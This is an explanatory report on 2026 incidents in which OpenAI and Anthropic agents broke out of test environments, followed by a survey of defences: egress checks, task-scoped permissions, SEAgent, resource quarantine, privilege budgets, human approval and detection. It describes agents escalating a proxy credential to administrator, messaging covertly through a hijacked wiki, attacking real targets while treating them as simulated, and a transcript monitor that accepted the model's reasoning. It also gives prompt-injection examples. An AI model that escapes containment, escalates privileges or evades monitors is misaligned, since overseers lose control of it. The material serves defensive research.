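On 13 August, before either company had published its full account, Huang described OpenAI's case as one with "no misconfiguration in it". That now looks too generous, because the case involved failures of operation as well as alignment. OpenAI had given many workloads the same proxy credential, and agents used a flaw to turn it into an administrator's. Staff also let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July without understanding how the agents had been communicating.

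OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, although Huang also writes that neither company's monitoring noticed anything. The weakness was in how staff interpreted and passed on the warnings, so more alerts alone would not have fixed it.

The number of flaws used in the escape is also uncertain. Huang says the agents found eight flaws in the proxy on their way out. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit eight flaws to OpenAI. But OpenAI says its models identified some of the reported flaws during its review, so the escape may not have needed all eight.

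#### Anthropic's case had an alignment failure too

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent). Huang agreed. Anthropic revised this view in a longer assessment in September and now sees two alignment problems: Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

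The main evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic changed the evidence in Mythos 5's transcripts and restarted the model from various points in its run. When the changes made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's explanation that the model simply believed the prompt.

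Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model continued much less often.

Huang was encouraged that the research model stopped its attack, and suggested using its behaviour as an example for training. Anthropic found that the model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

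Both cases therefore combined an operations failure with an alignment failure, which Huang's labels separate too neatly. The layers are more useful for finding where to add a control than for deciding on a single cause. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This supports Huang's practical advice, because a closed connection works whether the model is mistaken, reckless or both.

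### Making the declared boundary real

Huang proposes five checks for any agent run that involves tools. Two directly address the gap between what people tell an agent about its environment and what the environment allows.

The most basic measure is to block all egress by default and check before each run that the block works. A program inside the container tries to contact several outside services that an escaping agent might use, such as a public package registry. If any of them answers, the program cancels the run before the model starts. Huang points out that engineers often test whether permitted connections work but forget to test whether forbidden ones fail.

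This test would probably have revealed Anthropic's open connection. It would have missed the way out of OpenAI's sandbox, because direct connections were blocked and the agents escaped through unknown flaws. OpenAI needed to remove or isolate the proxy, or at least monitor its traffic.

Huang also proposes defining the boundary in a single file that a program can read. The file specifies whether the agent may use the internet and which addresses belong to the exercise. The harness generates the relevant part of the prompt from this file, and the network layer builds its firewall rules from it, so a change to the permitted addresses updates both. The harness also checks the actual network against the file before the run begins.

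Huang warns that the arrangement fails if somebody adds a sentence to the prompt by hand. If the file is wrong, the prompt and the firewall will have the same wrong boundary. A list of addresses is too coarse for an agent that manages a cloud, so the same file would also have to determine the agent's role.

Anthropic has adopted rules that overlap with these proposals. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) asks outside organizations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Testers must also monitor each run and end it if the model leaves its assigned scope.

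Huang wants to make sure that statements in the prompt, such as "you have no internet access", are true. Anthropic instead tells testers to replace such statements with instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a false statement may lead the model to conclude that everything it can reach is simulated. The two ideas work well together, since Huang's file could generate instructions as easily as statements.

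Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, which addresses one of the main pressures behind OpenAI's incident. Before the real evaluation starts, it asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, which might reveal flaws that a simple connection test would miss.

Monitoring is useful, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions during a run, caught the behaviour reliably. Huang's suggested triggers avoid this weakness because they respond to events, such as an unlisted connection or an upload to a public registry, regardless of the model's explanation.

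Some tests need the internet, so testers can't always cut the connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Safety in such a test depends on limiting what the agent may do online and stopping it quickly if it exceeds those limits.

### Regulators

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The incidents happened at about the same time but did not affect this date. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

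JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about their cases. The Commission was in talks with both companies in August, according to The Next Web (2026). A lawyer quoted in the Next Web article says a company can be fined simply for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

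Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has filed one such report about a separate case, in which its agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the incident happened in the spring and that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. A Commission spokesperson said such reports must state precisely what measures a company intends to take.

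## 2026: limiting permissions to the task

An agent that manages a cloud needs access to the control plane, so limiting what it can do there depends heavily on its permissions. Cloud platforms already offer several ways to narrow permissions, and in 2026 researchers proposed ways to fit them to the agent's current task.

### What clouds already offer

In the example permission graph, an agent with 5 permissions can replace a function's code, and the function can attach an administrator role to a machine. By taking both steps, the agent gains all N permissions in the account. Existing cloud controls can block either step.

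A permission ceiling, such as AWS's permissions boundary, limits what one identity can do. A ceiling on the agent's role doesn't prevent escalation if the agent can still deploy code to a function, because that code runs under the function's role. The ceiling has to go on the function's role. If it excludes attaching roles, the function can't gain administrator access that way.

An organization-wide rule that nobody may attach the administrator role to a machine removes the same edge in many accounts at once. It also protects against any function that a colleague adds later. Because the rule is set at the organization level, an administrator inside one account can't lift it.

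Zhu and Wang note in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) that AWS and Google Cloud both use separate permissions for creating a resource and giving it an identity. An administrator can therefore let the function start machines but attach only a role made for those machines.

Short-lived session credentials can carry fewer permissions than the role behind them. If the task is to read logs, the session can leave out the permission to replace code, which removes the edge from the agent to the function for the length of the session. Setting an expiry time without reducing permissions doesn't remove the edge. A deployment task needs the permission to replace code, so the edge returns in sessions for that task.

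A program can check infrastructure plans before they run and reject any that would let a function attach the administrator role. The check doesn't revoke that permission where it already exists, and an agent can bypass the check by calling the API directly.

| Control | Edge it removes | The agent's effective privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the agent's role that still allows deployment | None | N |
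| Ceiling on the function's role that excludes attaching roles | Function to administrator | 5 + 11 = 16 |
| Organization-wide denial of attaching the administrator role | Function to administrator | 17 |
| Function may attach only a machine role with 3 further permissions | Function to administrator, with a weaker edge in its place | 20 |
| Agent's session excludes replacing code | Agent to function, during that session | 4 |
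| Plan check | Function to administrator, if a plan would have created it | 17 |

Someone has to write each of these limits in advance, and most of them stay the same across tasks. The research designs are meant to add limits specific to each task.

### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues define escalation as any action outside the minimal set a request needs. Their defence, SEAgent, blocks certain flows of information that should not lead to a sensitive action, whatever the task is. It does not try to compute the minimal set.

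Before the agents start, developers label every tool. The label records what the tool acts on and whether it reads, writes or executes. It also records how sensitive the operation is, whether the results are private, and whether they are trustworthy. Agents and databases get simpler labels. For the tests, a language model drafted the labels and people corrected them.

While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to each other. Suppose a user asks one agent to read a text message, and the message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall an app. The graph contains a path from the agent that read the message, through the settings agent, to the uninstall tool. SEAgent checks this path against its rules before the tool runs. One rule forbids a path from an untrusted outside source to a write or execute tool of moderate or high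 sensitivity, so SEAgent can block the call without interpreting the message.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, which they extended with attacks planted in a document database, 7% to 80% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded against SEAgent. An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, stopped the ordinary injections in InjecAgent but let through 43% to 55% of the database attacks when the poisoned text reached its planning component.

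These attacks all try to use untrusted text to reach a sensitive tool, which the rules forbid, so almost none should succeed if the labels are correct. The evidence on confused-deputy attacks is more limited. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them, so they show in a single case that SEAgent stops a malicious search agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door.

SEAgent also interfered little with legitimate work. It wrongly blocked two of 214 everyday tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", before recording health data or booking an appointment. When SEAgent's memory component was switched on, however, accuracy fell from 74% to 50% on tasks with two tools, although it rose on the others.

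None of these tests involved infrastructure APIs, and a deployment agent would probably run into the Wikipedia problem constantly. It reads documentation and error reports from outside the company, then starts servers and changes networks. Under the same rule, reading one untrusted page would block the rest of the deployment. If the developers label the documentation as trusted, the rule won't block an instruction hidden in it.

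#### The assumption about attackers

Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate privileges only when attacked. The results on overeager agents contradict this, as do the incidents disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were pursuing tasks their developers had set and no outsider had planted instructions.

The assumption affects what SEAgent can catch, because each of its main rules applies only to paths that start from an untrusted or private source. An agent that oversteps while working only with trusted tools creates no such path, so SEAgent allows the action. It allows anything that no rule forbids, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. OpenAI's agents did pass messages to one another, but a company would normally label its own agents as trusted.

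An administrator could add a rule that forbids deleting a production database regardless of where the request came from, and SEAgent would enforce it against an overeager agent too. But Ji and colleagues did not test this use, and a rule about tool calls would not have stopped agents that escaped through an unknown flaw in a proxy.

### Permissions computed when work is assigned

People usually get permissions based on their job because nobody has time to set up a new account for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and immediately choose the permissions. Noyan built and measured such a system in September 2026 (*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*).

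The system grants a permission only if it meets three conditions. It must fall within the fixed ceiling for the department, and a classifier, which is a small language model, must predict that the task needs it. It also must not create a combination on a short list of forbidden ones, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites in a department that has no reason to do both. The agent receives credentials only for permissions that meet all three conditions.

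To test this, Noyan used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. Each permission scores one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 has 31 points. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks, which took about 14 minutes on one modest graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100.

The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Noyan attributes the gap to giving permissions by role rather than by task.

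The 84.4% figure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the test, 23 of the 100 tasks were missing at least one necessary permission. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two requirements for real use, and no setting met both. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a necessary permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to be at least 0.90.

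The other two components did little on ordinary tasks. Adding the ceilings to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points, only because they removed permissions that two tasks needed. The forbidden combinations came up only when Noyan removed the classifier to imitate an attacker who had bypassed it. The rules against them then cut the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair, so Noyan recommends enforcing the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, not before the task starts.

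Noyan's threat model includes misaligned agents as well as hijacked ones, so unlike SEAgent's, it doesn't require an attacker. But a language model generated the tasks, all of which were harmless, and the permissions were for office tools such as email and databases, not for cloud roles, where a single permission can lead to many others. For a deployment task in the worked graph, a perfect classifier would grant permission to replace the function's code, because the task needs it. The agent could then still become an administrator unless somebody had removed the other edge.

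### Checking a new resource before anyone can use it

That second edge appears when something creates a machine and gives it a highly privileged role. Zhu and Wang's design addresses this step. They observe that a request to create a resource can be entirely legitimate even when the resulting resource can do more than anyone intended.

In one example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated machine that can only read data. The payment is correct, the agent has permission to order machines, and the provider delivers one, but the machine has an administrator's credential. Every check on the order passes because none covers what the machine can do.

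Zhu and Wang split the process into six steps. The agent proposes to acquire a resource, and the system reserves the money or quota for it. The system then sends the order and quarantines whatever it receives so the agent can't use it. Fifth, it queries the provider about what the resource can actually do, including its role and network access. Last, it compares the response with the owner's limits and decides whether to activate the resource. If the response is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine.

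Even after activation, the agent gets only a reference to the resource, not the credential for it. A broker rechecks the limits at each use and issues a single-use permit.

The limits apply to the combination of everything the agent holds. An owner can allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish, but not both. Four free machines ordered under four names still count as four machines toward the limit. If the agent returns a purchase, it gets a refund, but the system keeps counting the old credential until somebody proves that it no longer works.

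The system made the right decision in all 60 of its main test cases, accepting 20 safe acquisitions and rejecting 40 unsafe ones. In another test, two real agent programs passed requests to a system that created Docker containers. Both safe requests went through, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorized start. The median time to check a complete case was about two milliseconds, excluding time spent on the network, storage and the provider.

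The results show that the software follows its own rules. No language model chose the requests, and the tests launched no cloud machines. Real services probably could not answer the question in the fifth step. Zhu and Wang searched 32 pieces of published material from four agent and commerce protocols and one benchmark for 39 facts the system needs. None supplied all 39, and 1,230 of the 1,248 entries were unavailable. Cloud providers do publish the roles attached to their machines, so the check may be easier there, but it would also have to determine which further roles each role can reach.

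In the worked graph, the system would quarantine the new machine, find the administrator role and block activation. This works only if the function's requests also go through the system, because the function starts the machine and a broker that monitors only the agent would miss that request.

### Making privilege a cost

The designs so far enforce limits around an agent but don't show it which of its options uses the most privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, which Parkinson and colleagues published in October 2026, proposes showing the agent how much privilege each option would use.

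An agent starts each task with a small baseline of permissions. It can request more within limits set by its owner, and each added permission is a lease that expires. Holding added permissions uses up a budget that slowly refills, so the agent can return a permission early to conserve the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the system withdraws all added permissions, and the agent must ask its owner for more.

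The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum covers every extra permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The main one has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send things outside. If φ is the fraction of these the agent has already had during the session, then

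s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The value of s is 1.5 with one part and 3 with two. The formula would make s infinite with three, and a fixed rule prohibits the third part anyway.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that must repair a failing program in a public code repository. The agent has already read comments from strangers, so one part is present and reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second part, so holding both permissions would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent first reads for six minutes, then asks for write access. Because it has made an earlier request, the rate is now about 14 units a minute. After six more minutes it finishes and hands both permissions back, having used 93 units in total. Asking for both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

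In a second example, an attacker plants an instruction in a comment to make the agent collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains leases to read eight private repositories, but its remaining allowance is too small for a ninth. The fixed rule blocks it from publishing, even after the leases have ended, because the agent may still have the code in its context.

The budget limits how much extra privilege an agent can hold and for how long, regardless of what the model does. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the agent can use at most 900 in an hour. That is enough for write access to five repositories throughout the hour if no multiplier applies, so the limit is fairly loose. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure rather than harm. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database with a single call, before any budget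 would have run out. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues recommend an outright ban or approval each time.

Their guarantee also holds only if every credential the agent can reach passes through the system, so the stray token at PocketOS would not have counted toward any budget. The proposal is a concept with a simulation, and it leaves open whether agents would respond to prices.

#### Do agents choose less when they can see it?

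Agents often choose a tool with more privileges than they need, even when one with fewer privileges would suffice. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested 11 models on 544 scenarios, and six of the models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of the scenarios. Models did this more often after a tool failed.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios to test part of the elastic idea. In one, an agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, and three bypass it, for instance by writing directly to the database. All six work, but each of the normal tools fails once with a temporary error. The study ran eight models with and without a note on each tool giving its type of privilege and an unenforced cost from 1 to 10.

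In the model with the largest drop, the notes halved premature use of a powerful tool, a reduction of 19.3 percentage points. Notes of the same length about response times had no such effect, so the models were reacting to the information about privilege. But on most models the notes only delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agent tried each normal tool once and, when they failed, used a powerful one instead of retrying.

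Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Almost half the tasks still failed or used more privilege than necessary. The study describes visible privilege as an easy addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it, and its results support that. The newest models it tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so later models may behave differently.

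Training may change the habit more than information does. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained an agent to finish tasks with as little authority as possible. On 200 tasks of kinds not seen in training, the agent acted safely in all 1,020 runs, compared with 689 for an untrained agent given the same written instruction. The researchers chose the most stable of three training runs, and they suspect that their tasks were too easy. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would act when a deployment is broken and it has access to a colleague's password.

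### Who decides what a task needs

Every design in this section needs a way to decide how much permission is enough for a task. SEAgent relies on labels, Zhu and Wang's design on an owner's limits, elastic least privilege on an envelope and prices, and Noyan's design on a classifier's prediction.

The developer of ordinary software decides which permissions it needs, and others can check that decision against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no developer who knows its purpose and no fixed program to inspect, because it in effect writes a new program for each task.

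When an agent's task runs fixed code, no model has to predict which permissions it needs. PrivLess, a tool by Yeboah-Duako and Datta, can identify the permissions a function needs from its code and generate a policy for that function alone. For the function in the worked graph, PrivLess could show that most of its 12 permissions are never used. Each permission an administrator removes also reduces what the agent can reach.

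For some agents, the permissions a task needs could be worked out before the agent acts. Christodorescu and colleagues describe designs in which the agent first writes a program for the whole task, so that other software can analyse the program before it runs. The analysis shows which permissions the plan uses, but not whether the plan fits the request. If an agent is asked to delete a test copy of a database and mistakes the production database for it, the analysis will show that the program needs permission to delete the production database.

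#### What a wrong guess costs

If a guess is too narrow, the agent gets an error and can't continue until somebody helps, but the excess privilege from a guess that is too broad has no visible effect until there is an attack or a mistake. Noyan measured both kinds of wrong guess for two classifiers, the small trained one and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given six examples.

| Classifier and setting | Average excess risk per task, in points | Tasks missing a needed permission |
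|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, strictest | 0.42 | 27% |
| Small classifier, recommended | 0.53 | 21% |
| Small classifier, most permissive | 0.97 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended | 0.91 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, most permissive | 2.88 | 10% |

At the recommended setting, an organization that ran 1,000 tasks a day would have about 210 stop with the small classifier and 140 with Haiku, but Haiku would leave about 70% more excess risk. Which is better depends on what the permissions can do. Blocked work is probably the bigger problem for an agent that answers questions about sales figures. If an agent can replace code in production, a single excess permission can do more harm than many interruptions.

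Better models would not remove all the errors. A third of the small classifier's excess risk came from a single permission, reading the database, which covered both harmless and confidential tables. No classifier could grant access to the harmless tables without also exposing the confidential ones. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would help more than further training. AWS and Google Cloud already let administrators limit many permissions to named resources, so cloud roles may be less affected, but the classifier would then also have to predict the right names.

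Errors also occur when an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more permissions, as with the second issue in the GitLab example. A system that fixes permissions in advance has to stop the agent at that point, while one that extends them on request must determine whether to trust text the agent has just read.

#### Whether a model may decide

Christodorescu and colleagues are sceptical of letting a model make security decisions. If it correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. Nobody can prove that a model will always apply a policy, and the researchers think provable security may be impossible for a system that relies on one to do so.

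Noyan replies, in effect, that the classifier has an easier task than the models people worry about. It reads the user's request before the agent starts, so nothing the agent encounters later can influence it. It only chooses among 15 permissions and doesn't have to judge the agent's reasoning. A small model did this about as well as Haiku, so Noyan argues that the classifier doesn't need to grow as agents do.

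This argument is good when the concern is an agent that manipulates its supervisor, but weaker when an attacker can get text into the request itself, for example through a bug report that a user pastes in. Noyan accepts that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". None of the tests included a poisoned description.

The two positions are compatible if the model can only take permissions away. An administrator sets a ceiling that the model can't change, and the model chooses a smaller set for each task. At worst, the model removes nothing, and the agent has everything under the ceiling, as it would without the model. But the ceiling has to account for the whole graph. In the worked example, it must block the function's edge to the administrator role, because a correct prediction for a deployment task leaves the agent's edge to the function in place.

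### Human approval

When an agent lacks a permission, most designs eventually refer the decision to a person. SEAgent can show a warning with a choice to allow the action once or always, elastic least privilege sends requests to the owner, and Noyan's system would send over a fifth of its tasks to a person.

People review permission prompts poorly when the prompts come often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite its finding that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

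A high approval rate could mean that most requests are safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

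Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands the classifier missed, so 110 would have got through even if both had reviewed every command.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with a database they depend on. Anthropic also has a product to promote. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, it reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The gap in the controlled study is so large that correcting for these problems probably wouldn't reverse it.

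Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier also stopped this action, after detecting that the role didn't match the request.

A classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine cannot serve as a security boundary. After improvements, it missed 7% of test attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

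How a request is presented to the reviewer seems to matter. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down for quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people do read plans. A reviewer can judge a deployment better from one request that lists every resource it will delete than from fifty separate commands. Elastic least privilege follows the same reasoning. In its prompt injection example, the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to summarize comments. The system writes that request from its own records, since a hijacked agent might describe it misleadingly.

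### Detection after the fact

An organization can also let an action proceed and raise an alarm afterwards. Google Cloud's *Persistence* page describes an alert triggered when an AI agent grants someone a sensitive role. The detector finds the change in the cloud's activity log and rates its severity medium or high depending on the role. The alert names the agent, the role and the account that received it.

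Google advises the security team to contact the project's owner and consider deleting the agent. If the agent used a service account, the team can delete that account and replace the project's keys, although other programs that rely on the account will lose access. The team should also look for unfamiliar machines, accounts and users that the agent may have created.

The alert covers only escalation in which an agent grants a role. In the worked graph, the agent replaces a function's code, and the function attaches an existing role to a machine. The agent grants no role in either step, so the alert probably wouldn't fire. It also depends on Google recognizing the caller as an agent, which is difficult when an agent on a laptop uses an engineer's own access.

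Task predictions could help catch more suspicious activity. Noyan's system has a mode that blocks nothing and records every task that uses a permission outside the predicted set. A deployment agent that edits account permissions would stand out. But at the recommended setting, about a fifth of legitimate tasks need a permission the classifier didn't predict, so a company with 1,000 tasks a day could get about 200 false alarms. OpenAI's staff had far fewer alerts to read in June 2026, when they investigated a real one about their agents and let the test continue.
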